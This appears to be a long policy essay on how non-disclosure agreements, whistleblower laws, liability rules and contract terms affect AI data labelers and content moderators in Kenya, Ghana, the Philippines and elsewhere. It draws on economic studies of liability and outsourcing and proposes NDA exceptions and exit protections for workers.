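Equidem, a labor rights group, interviewed 113 data labelers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of the 105 people Equidem approached in Colombia declined to take part, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organizers and union leaders blamed NDAs.

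That is probably part of the explanation, but the organizers were speaking for people who had refused to talk. Some of those people may have feared losing their jobs even without an NDA, or may not have wanted to describe disturbing videos to a stranger.

The interviews are better evidence of what an NDA can do to someone who signs it. A young Kenyan labeler called Onyango said he could not share anything with his family: "I have kept everything bottled inside of me." Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee say many workers were also too afraid to tell their therapists what they had seen. This could make treatment much less useful, since a therapist needs to know what is causing the nightmares.

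The moderators and labelers suing Meta in Kenya found lawyers despite their NDAs, and Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee do not say that NDAs kept anyone from seeing a lawyer. Other workers, though, may have been too frightened to look for one.

### Reports to a regulator

An NDA is least likely to stop a report to a public authority. American courts can refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a contract when enforcing it would do the public more harm than good. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying* (1972), the owners of an oil well hired a company to survey it and made the company promise secrecy. The company found that the well ran under a neighbor's land and told the neighbor. The owners sued for breach of contract and lost, because a federal appeals court would not enforce a promise to conceal a possible crime.

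The company in that case was a contractor that had broken its agreement with a client. A labeling firm that discovered that a developer had sent it stolen medical records could make the same argument. It would have more trouble if it merely thought the developer's prices were unfair.

Statutes give individual workers more certainty. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows employees and freelancers to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. But it protects them only from claims under trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. The provision on officials also covers only American ones, so a labeler in Nairobi could not rely on it when reporting to Kenya's labor ministry.

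### Lawsuits and evidence for a court

An ordinary NDA does not take away a worker's right to sue. A clause that sends disputes to private arbitration or forbids group lawsuits can do much more to keep a case out of court, but it is separate from the NDA, even if both appear in the same document. A worker who needs to use confidential papers can ask the judge to keep them out of the public file.

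The company could sue the worker in return. It would usually have to prove that the disclosure caused a loss, or persuade a judge to order the worker to stop. A judge is unlikely to award damages or order silence over a disclosure of unpaid wages, but defending even a weak claim costs money. A $2,000 legal bill would be almost nine months' pay for Grace, the worker in Nairobi.

An NDA is a poor reason to withhold evidence that a court demands. A judge who needs to know whether a developer set a contractor's shifts can order either company to produce their contract, and can limit who sees the prices in it. American federal courts can also order people and companies in the United States to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit. Kenyan moderators could therefore ask a federal court in California for Meta's contract with Sama, though the judge could refuse. These powers help only after someone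 has started a case or is close to starting one.

### Unions, doctors and reporters

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees discuss pay and conditions with coworkers, a union or a reporter, even if their workplace has no union. An employer generally cannot use an NDA to stop them. The act does not protect people who are truly self-employed, and Scale classifies the people on its platforms as self-employed. It also does not entitle anyone to publish real trade secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model.

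California bars employers from requiring employees to keep their wages or working conditions secret, though employees must still protect proprietary information. A rater employed there could tell a newspaper that she spent eight unpaid hours a week waiting, but could not publish the questions she was rating.

EU trade secrets law lets workers disclose a trade secret to their representatives if the representatives need it to do their job. Kenya's constitution protects the right to take part in a union's activities, which would be a good argument against an NDA that forbade union members to discuss their hours.

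Fewer rules specifically address talking to a doctor. A company would gain little by suing a worker for telling a psychiatrist that she had watched videos of killings, and few judges would sympathize with the company. The main danger is that she may not seek help because she believes the NDA forbids it. Since October 2025, an NDA in England and Wales cannot stop victims of crime from seeking help from a doctor, a lawyer or close family. Most labelers who fall ill from watching videos are not victims of crime in that sense, but a similar rule could cover them.

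Statements to the press have the least protection. The Speak Out Act, a 2022 US law, prevents courts from enforcing an NDA in a dispute over alleged sexual harassment or assault if the person signed it before the dispute arose. It would help a rater whose supervisor had harassed her, but not one complaining only about pay.

English courts sometimes allow disclosure to the press in the public interest. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967), a former sales manager of a laundry company had given a newspaper documents that allegedly showed price-fixing. The Court of Appeal let him argue that the public was entitled to know. The public interest in a labeling firm's illegal wages might be just as strong, but a worker would take a considerable risk by relying on that argument without legal advice.

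### Whistleblower laws and contractors' workers

Being allowed to speak does not help a worker much if she loses her job for it. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for certain reports, but they differ on whether they cover someone who works for a contractor.

| | EU Whistleblower Directive | California law, including SB 53 | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
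|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's employee | Covered | Covered against the contractor for reporting violations of law | Covered against the contractor |
| Self-employed worker | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Reports of unpaid wages | Only if national law adds them | Covered | Possibly, if federal law was broken during AI work |
| Statements to the press | Covered in some circumstances | Employees may discuss their own pay and conditions | Not covered |

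The EU directive expressly protects people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A report does not breach their NDA if they reasonably believe it is necessary to reveal a violation the directive covers. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But the directive covers only certain areas of EU law, including data protection, product safety and, since August 2026, the AI Act. It could protect a French labeler who reports an illegal use of personal data, but protection for reporting unpaid overtime depends on French law. A worker in Nairobi would struggle to use the directive against a Kenyan employer.

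California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations to a government agency. A GlobalLogic employee in California could therefore report the company for unpaid wages. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on catastrophic AI risks, also protects some warnings about dangers that do not break any law, but only if they come from employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that neither law protects self-employed contractors, and that SB 53 does not protect companies that evaluate models. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial amount for a large developer, though the employee can also sue.

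California had considered going further. SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden a developer's contractors and subcontractors to stop their employees from reporting violations and certain dangers, according to the California Legislature's summary. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that a state task force later recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. The final version of SB 53 did not adopt that recommendation.

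The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader in this respect. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect their reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and supervisors, and no contract could waive that protection. A worker who won a case would get her job back with double back pay.

The bill covers violations of federal law "committed during the development, deployment, or use of artificial intelligence." That could include a contractor's failure to pay labelers the federal minimum wage, although the bill's sponsors seem to have had safety in mind. It would not include a violation of a state's higher minimum wage.

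Its main weakness for contractors' workers is that it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work. If Google asked GlobalLogic to remove a rater who had complained to Congress, the rater would have a claim against GlobalLogic but probably none against Google. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find the same gap for researchers at outside organizations that test models. They recommend covering anyone, including organizations, to whom a developer has given access to a private AI system under a written agreement. This wording could also protect a testing firm that lost a developer's business for reporting a danger.

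US law already protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing. In May 2026 the Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which would replace "employee" with the broader term "protected individual" in the rules for defense contractors.

The AI bill has made much less progress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee the same day. LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Gitau and colleagues were still proposing amendments in July. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

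### What happened when states limited NDAs

Limits on non-disclosure agreements in three American states offer evidence of how much the agreements suppress complaints. California and New Jersey introduced theirs in 2019, and Illinois did so in 2020. California's law covers information about any unlawful act at work, while New Jersey's covers only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. They compared how reviews changed in the three states that had changed their NDA rules with how they changed in states that had not. They also compared industries where NDAs are common with those where they are rarer. If the laws had made people less afraid to speak, reviews should have changed most where more people had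 signed NDAs.

The average rating fell by about 6 percent, which would be about 0.2 stars for an employer with 3.5, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. The section for an employer's faults grew about 8 percent longer, while the section for its strengths did not change. Most of the fall in ratings was at companies that already had low ones.

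Sockin and colleagues think workers became more willing to report bad treatment, not that employers began to treat them worse. An earlier version of the study, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), supports this. Reviewers became about 20 percent less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job title, and there were signs that complaints to federal agencies had increased. News coverage could account for 20 to 30 percent of the effects on ratings and on hiding details. A government that limits NDAs should therefore make sure workers hear about the limits.

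Reporters seem to have learned more too. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that companies affected by such laws received more press coverage, and that the articles became more negative. The increase was mainly at companies with many employees and a high public profile, which describes Google better than a small labeling firm.

Limiting NDAs may also have drawbacks. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that after states weakened NDAs covering sexual harassment, startups hired fewer women, perhaps because they feared lawsuits, but promoted more women. A law covering complaints about pay and hours might not have a similar effect, since anyone can make those complaints.

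The Glassdoor study is good evidence that NDAs suppress complaints, because it separates the effect of the laws from national trends. But it covers American workers who post reviews, so the 24 percent figure can't predict what would happen in Nairobi. A Kenyan labeler may depend more on one employer and be less able to pay a lawyer. She might have more to reveal if the law changed, but fear of losing her job or being sued without a lawyer might still keep her quiet.

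### What should stay secret

Developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A labeler who describes an unreleased model to a competitor can undo years of planning. Labelers also see private conversations, medical questions and home videos from people who have not agreed to let strangers talk about them. A red-teamer may learn how to make a model explain a dangerous weapon, or find an unfixed security flaw.

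Protecting legitimate secrets doesn't require a worker to hide her wages. It is harder to decide what she may disclose when the same fact reveals both misconduct and something that deserves protection. If a tester discovers that a supposedly isolated test is connected to the internet, a regulator should hear about it immediately, but publishing the login details could help criminals. A moderator may need to tell her therapist that she saw a child die, but the therapist does not need the child's name.

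An exception could deal with this by letting workers tell anyone about their own conditions, while limiting who may hear more sensitive details. Both the worker's NDA and the contract between the contractor and the developer could include the following terms:

1. Workers may tell anyone about their own pay, hours, targets, injuries and treatment, and describe in general terms the kinds of material they handle. They may name the contractor and, unless this would reveal an unreleased product, the developer.
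2. Workers may discuss anything they need to, in confidence, with a lawyer, a doctor, a counselor or a union representative.
3. Workers and contractors may report a suspected violation of law or a serious danger to any competent public authority, in any country, without telling the other party first. They may also give evidence in legal proceedings.
4. Outside these confidential discussions, reports and proceedings, they must not reveal other people's personal data, details of unreleased models, unfixed security flaws or instructions for causing serious harm. Even there, they should reveal only what is necessary.
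5. Neither the contractor nor the developer may punish anyone for a disclosure these terms allow, or ask another company to do so.
6. Workers must receive a copy of the agreement, in a language they understand, before they start work.

Under these terms, Grace could tell a reporter that Meta recorded her bathroom breaks, but she could not pass on a video from a customer's glasses. A contractor could warn a labor inspector that a developer's price was too low to cover legal wages. If the developer ended the contract in retaliation, the contractor would have a claim but would still have to prove the motive.

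Union representatives could leak what they hear, but the second term requires confidentiality, and a complaint about pay rarely requires details of a model. Workers could also use the first term to make false accusations. Defamation law already deals with those, and an NDA is a poor substitute because it also suppresses true accusations.

A more serious problem is that companies could keep using broad NDAs, knowing that most workers will never challenge them. Gitau and colleagues propose borrowing a rule from American securities law, Rule 21F-17, which makes it illegal to impede a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company can break the rule by using a clause that could discourage reports, even if it never enforces the clause. A similar rule for data work would let a regulator act against an agreement like Sama's without waiting for a worker to risk a lawsuit. Developers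 could act sooner by refusing to hire contractors whose NDAs lack these exceptions. Amazon, which already asks whether labelers on its marketplace have signed NDAs, could also review the agreements themselves.

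## Does liability improve conduct or move the work elsewhere?

Liability should encourage a company to prevent harm, but only if the company expects to pay for that harm. Suppose a red-teaming firm could spend $200,000 a year on engineers who check that its tests are isolated from the internet, and this would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $500,000 a year to $100,000. The $400,000 saving is twice the engineers' cost, so they are worth hiring.

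If the firm alone is liable and has only $2 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that. Hiring the engineers would lower its expected payments by just $80,000, so it does not hire them. A liable developer that could pay the full $10 million would save $400,000 in expected payments, so it would be willing to cover the engineers' salaries. But if victims identify who was responsible in only one case in four, the developer would save just $100,000 and would have no financial reason to cover the salaries either.

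| Who is liable | Expected payments without the engineers | Expected payments with them | Saving | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor with $2 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | No |
| Developer, every accident comes to light | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Developer, one accident in four comes to light | $125,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 | No |

The developer would break even if half the accidents came to light. Disclosure, audits and limits on NDAs make liability more effective because they make accidents more likely to come to light. Courts could instead multiply the damages by four, but the developer would have even more to gain from hiding an accident.

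### Contractors that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof." In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. A judgment-proof company may take too little care, and it may accept dangerous work that it would refuse if it had to pay for all the harm.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The table above assumes strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. Under strict liability, the red-teaming firm would need more than $5 million in assets before the engineers were worth their cost. Under negligence it would need only $4 million, because hiring them would remove all of its expected payments instead of four-fifths. With $2 million it would not hire them under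 either rule.

Insurance may not help unless the firm is required to buy it. Full cover at a fair price would cost the firm $500,000 a year without the engineers, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell expects a firm in this position to buy too little insurance or none. If the developer's contract requires full cover, the effect on the firm's conduct depends on what the insurer can check. An insurer that can confirm the engineers are doing their job might charge $100,000 instead of $500,000, which would make hiring them worthwhile. The insurer would have more trouble checking whether a supervisor at a labeling firm lets people take a break after a violent video.

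A government could also bar companies from dangerous work unless they have enough assets. Shavell (2005) points out that this keeps out some companies that would take too many risks, but it also harms those that fall short of the requirement. A small, careful labeling firm in Nairobi could lose its business to a multinational such as Teleperformance. Holding the developer liable would let the small firm keep working, and the richer developer would be responsible for whatever the firm could not pay.

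### Does dangerous work move to small firms?

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

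Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested whether companies commonly avoid liability this way. They focused on dangers that take years to make someone ill, because a small company may have closed by the time its workers sue. They used regressions to study how many small firms entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed substantially. They concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20 percent, a figure Brooks (2002) quotes in *Liability and Organizational Choice*.

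That would be a very large effect, but an increase in small firms does not prove that large ones were avoiding damages. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows mathematically that small firms can also multiply when every company can pay in full. If liability makes large-scale production disproportionately expensive, existing companies produce less and new ones enter. The comparison with data work is also imperfect, because post-traumatic stress disorder usually appears sooner than an occupational cancer, so a labeling firm has less time to disappear before claims arise.

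Brooks found the opposite pattern in oil shipping. After the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress and many coastal states greatly increased liability for spills. The share of domestic crude oil shipments that the big oil companies carried themselves rose from 28.8 percent in 1989 to 62.2 percent in 1990, and was about 67 percent in 1996. The amount they carried roughly doubled, even though total shipments fell. Industry groups had predicted that these companies would leave the shipping to small operators with old ships and little money.

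Brooks's explanation is that the oil companies could not be sure of escaping liability by hiring someone else. Several states made the owner of the oil liable as well as the ship's operator, and an operator with few assets has less reason to prevent a spill. In one numerical example, a company hires a supplier with few assets only if the chance of having to pay the supplier's unpaid damages is below 70 percent. If the damage from an accident doubles, the threshold falls to about 57 percent. Greater liability can therefore lead a company to do the work itself, provided that it would still bear some of the liability if it outsourced.

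The speed of the change is a little puzzling because the main federal law did not pass until August 1990, though the companies may have anticipated it. Many of them also moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names that did not mention the parent company, so they were still trying to limit their losses. Still, the oil case is a good reason to doubt that developers facing liability would choose the poorest contractors they could find. Some might hire their labelers directly instead.

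### What happened when parent companies gained protection

A 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, let researchers study the reverse situation, in which a large company becomes less likely to pay for a smaller one's harm. Federal law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and courts in some parts of the country had also made parent companies pay for insolvent subsidiaries that they controlled or could have controlled. The Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had directly operated the polluting facility. Elsewhere, parents already had similar protection.

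Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two sets of regions over the five years after the decision. Toxic ground pollution rose by about 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to the others. Those plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer production changes aimed at reducing pollution. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts.

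This is strong evidence that liability affects conduct. The study covered 6,953 parent companies and compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, so trouble at one company or in one industry is unlikely to explain the result. But the effect was modest. A parent can also order its subsidiary to buy safer equipment, whereas a developer has to bargain with an independent contractor. Liability might therefore change contractors' conduct less than it changed subsidiaries', except where the developer already controls much of the work.

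State laws on toxic waste provide some evidence that stricter liability improves conduct. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of states that made polluters pay for cleanup even without negligence rose from 27 to 40. Alberini and Austin found that these laws made spills less severe, but the effect appeared only after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to pass such laws. They also saw signs that risky work had passed to smaller firms. A later version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, suggests that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, although their number had not necessarily grown. Strict liability can apparently reduce harm overall while still pushing some of the most dangerous work towards companies that cannot pay for the damage.

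### Making clothing companies check wages

The closest parallel to underpaid data work comes from American clothing factories in the 1990s. Manufacturers designed and cut the clothes, then paid small contractors to sew them. A contractor with 35 employees underpaid them by about $11,850 a year on average. It had about an 8 percent chance of a government inspection in any year, and the typical penalty was $1,086. Even if it had to repay a full year's unpaid wages when caught, its expected cost for breaking the law was only about $1,000 a year.

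The US Labor Department then pressured the manufacturers. Federal law lets it block shipments of goods made by underpaid workers, and retailers had begun to demand such frequent deliveries that a blocked shipment could cost more than the missing wages. To get their clothes released, manufacturers agreed to monitor their contractors and make sure workers received their back pay. Like liability for damages, this pressure gave the manufacturers a financial reason to care what their contractors did.

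Weil (2005), in *Public Enforcement/Private Monitoring*, used surveys of randomly selected contractors to study the results. In Southern California in 2000, the differences were large:

| Monitoring by manufacturers | Contractors that obeyed the minimum wage law | Violations per 100 workers | Unpaid wages per worker per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 44 | $10.26 |
| At least one kind | 57% | 23 | $5.72 |
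| Payroll reviews and unannounced visits | 74% | 9 | $0.93 |

Differences in contractors' size, age and products explain some of this gap. After adjusting for these, weak monitoring made no clear difference, but contractors subject to both payroll reviews and unannounced visits still had about 20 fewer violations per 100 workers than those with weaker monitoring. The U.S. Department of Labor reported a similar pattern around San Francisco, where 90 percent of the most thoroughly monitored shops complied.

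Manufacturers might have chosen contractors that already paid properly, which seems to explain why thorough monitoring made no measurable difference among established contractors. New contractors had no reputation to go by, and among them thorough monitoring was associated with 22 fewer violations per 100 workers, so it probably did change their behavior. Choosing better contractors can also help if it means new ones must pay legal wages to find customers.

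A randomized trial in Bangladesh avoids this selection problem. Multinational clothing companies enforced a legal requirement for safety committees at 41 of 84 supplier factories, chosen at random. Those factories complied with the law more often, and safety indicators improved.

The American program worked better in some regions than in others. In New York, the share of contractors obeying the minimum wage law rose from 65 percent in 1999 to 87 percent in 2001, but in Southern California it fell from 49 percent in 1998 to 44 percent in 2000. The surveys covered only contractors still in business in those regions, so they cannot show whether monitoring sent any sewing abroad. The American clothing industry was already losing work to imports.

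A regulator could try something similar with AI by forbidding a developer to use a batch of labels until the people who made them had been paid. A developer in a hurry to release a model would probably fear that delay more than a bill for unpaid wages. There is a partial precedent in privacy law: in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

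### Does accountability drive the work away?

Data work is easier to move than a sewing workshop. Silva argues that companies can quickly shift it across borders, which puts pressure on governments to weaken labor protections. Supporters of Kenya's outsourcing bill cite the threat of lost investment to argue for changing the law.

A modest liability should not be enough to make a developer move the work to a country where nobody could sue. In the earlier example, injuries to 1,000 labelers cost $200,000 a year. Giving 1,000 new people two weeks of training at $4 an hour would alone cost $320,000, so the move would take more than a year and a half to pay for itself. A developer might well move, though, if it expected many large and unpredictable claims like the August 2026 suit in which 30 workers are seeking about $28 million from Meta and Sama.

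Real departures are hard to interpret because several things usually happen at once. Sama announced its 1,108 layoffs on April 16, 2026, after Meta ended a major contract. According to Capital FM, Sama had tried to keep the work and failed, so the decision seems to have been Meta's. Grace told Arends that the workers heard the reason was the Swedish newspaper report about Meta's camera glasses. She said Meta emptied the task queues around midnight on the day the report came out, and a search for the source of the leak followed. She recalled the warning as "if we find you, we are going to deal with you."

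If Grace is right about the timing, the report probably caused the interruption. Meta may have wanted to punish a leak, or to stop strangers from watching its customers' private footage, which many readers of the report would have welcomed. Annepeace Alwala, Sama's head in Kenya, gave the more ordinary explanation that "client programs evolve" in the outsourcing industry. The Kenyan lawsuits are a less convincing explanation, because Meta was still buying AI work from Sama almost four years after Daniel Motaung sued both companies. Bad publicity seems to have mattered more than legal liability, if either did.

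The lawsuits more likely explain why Facebook moderation moved earlier from Kenya to Ghana. In April 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the *Guardian* reported that about 150 people were moderating content for Meta in Accra. They worked for Majorel, the company that was meant to replace Sama in Nairobi. Some of them described depression, insomnia and drug use, much like the moderators in Kenya.

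Critics of Meta see the move of moderation work to Ghana as an escape from the Kenyan courts. Majorel, however, said that the 2023 court orders protecting the old moderators' contracts prevented it from doing the work in Nairobi, and Meta needed someone to review posts while the case went on. If so, the work moved because of a temporary court order, and the prospect of paying damages may have had little influence. Lower costs or the need for moderators who spoke particular languages may also have contributed. Lawyers were soon preparing claims in Ghana too, so the move did not put Meta beyond legal challenge.

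Google left Appen in 2024, but not in response to liability, because no court had held Google responsible for Appen's conduct. A year earlier, American raters had won a raise to $14.50 an hour with the Alphabet Workers Union's support. Google may have wanted cheaper workers. It may also have wanted fewer suppliers or better ratings, either of which would fit its stated aim of efficiency. Appen told investors that its large customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities." It would help to know what the new suppliers paid, because if they paid $14.50 or more, the raise was probably not the reason Google left.

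Developers also drop contractors for reasons unrelated to worker complaints, as Google did with Scale after Meta's investment. Since large contracts end fairly often, some will coincidentally end soon after a lawsuit or a pay raise. A proper test would compare how long developers keep contractors that have labor disputes with how long they keep similar contractors that don't, but no such comparison seems to exist.

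How much liability encourages relocation also depends on which contractors the law covers. If Kenya alone made clients pay for injuries to labelers, a developer could avoid the rule by hiring people in Ghana. California's garment law has the same weakness, since a brand can buy its clothes elsewhere. A law in the developer's home country or main market could cover its contractors in both Kenya and Ghana, so moving work between them would not reduce its liability. The developer could still have AI models do more of the labeling. Some people would lose their jobs as a result, though that might be an improvement where the work involves watching footage of killings.

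### Leaving without abandoning the workers

A developer sometimes has a good reason to leave a contractor, but the workers still lose their income. Kenyan law requires an employer to give at least a month's notice of redundancy and to pay at least 15 days' wages for each year of service. After more than ten years at Sama, Grace would be entitled to at least 150,000 shillings, or about $1,150. But the contractor owes this money just when its biggest customer has stopped paying, and if it depended on that customer, it may not have the money.

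The contract between the two companies could address this by requiring the developer to give three months' notice and keep paying during that time. If all 1,108 people whom Sama laid off earned what Grace did, three months' wages would total about $765,000, which is very little for Meta. Workers would not have to continue dangerous or intrusive work during the notice period. Meta could have stopped the work that night and kept paying people while they looked for other jobs. If the contractor had been stealing wages, the developer could pay the workers directly.

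Workers may need other help too. Grace told Arends that Sama offered only counseling, from people she had seen spending their lunch breaks with senior managers. Independent counseling would be easier to trust, and it should continue for a while after the job ends because symptoms can appear late. Workers also need copies of their contracts and records of their hours before they lose access to the contractor's systems. According to Silva, workers at Covalen in Dublin, whose staff do work for Meta that includes AI training, went on strike in January 2026 partly over redundancy terms.

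When a developer replaces one contractor with another in the same country, the law could also let the workers keep their jobs. British law often does this by transferring employees to the new contractor on their existing terms. A similar rule might have helped Sama's moderators when Meta chose Majorel in Nairobi, but it would have been little use once the work moved to Accra.

Retaliation needs a separate rule, since a developer could give three months' notice and still be punishing people for complaining. Since 2024, California has presumed that an employer is retaliating if it punishes a worker within 90 days of certain complaints, and the employer must give a legitimate reason. A legislature could apply the same presumption to clients. If the law treated the leak to the Swedish newspaper as a protected complaint, Meta would have had to explain why it left Sama about two months later, but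 Google would not have had to explain its exit from Appen, because a year had passed since the raise.

The main objection to exit rules is that they would make outsourcing firms more expensive than platforms, where a developer can stop sending tasks at any time. Developers might then move work from people with employment contracts to people without them. To prevent this, the rules would have to cover platforms too, perhaps by basing notice pay on each person's recent earnings. An Egyptian worker who made $59 a month would receive $177 for three months' notice. The platform would already have the payment records needed to calculate this.
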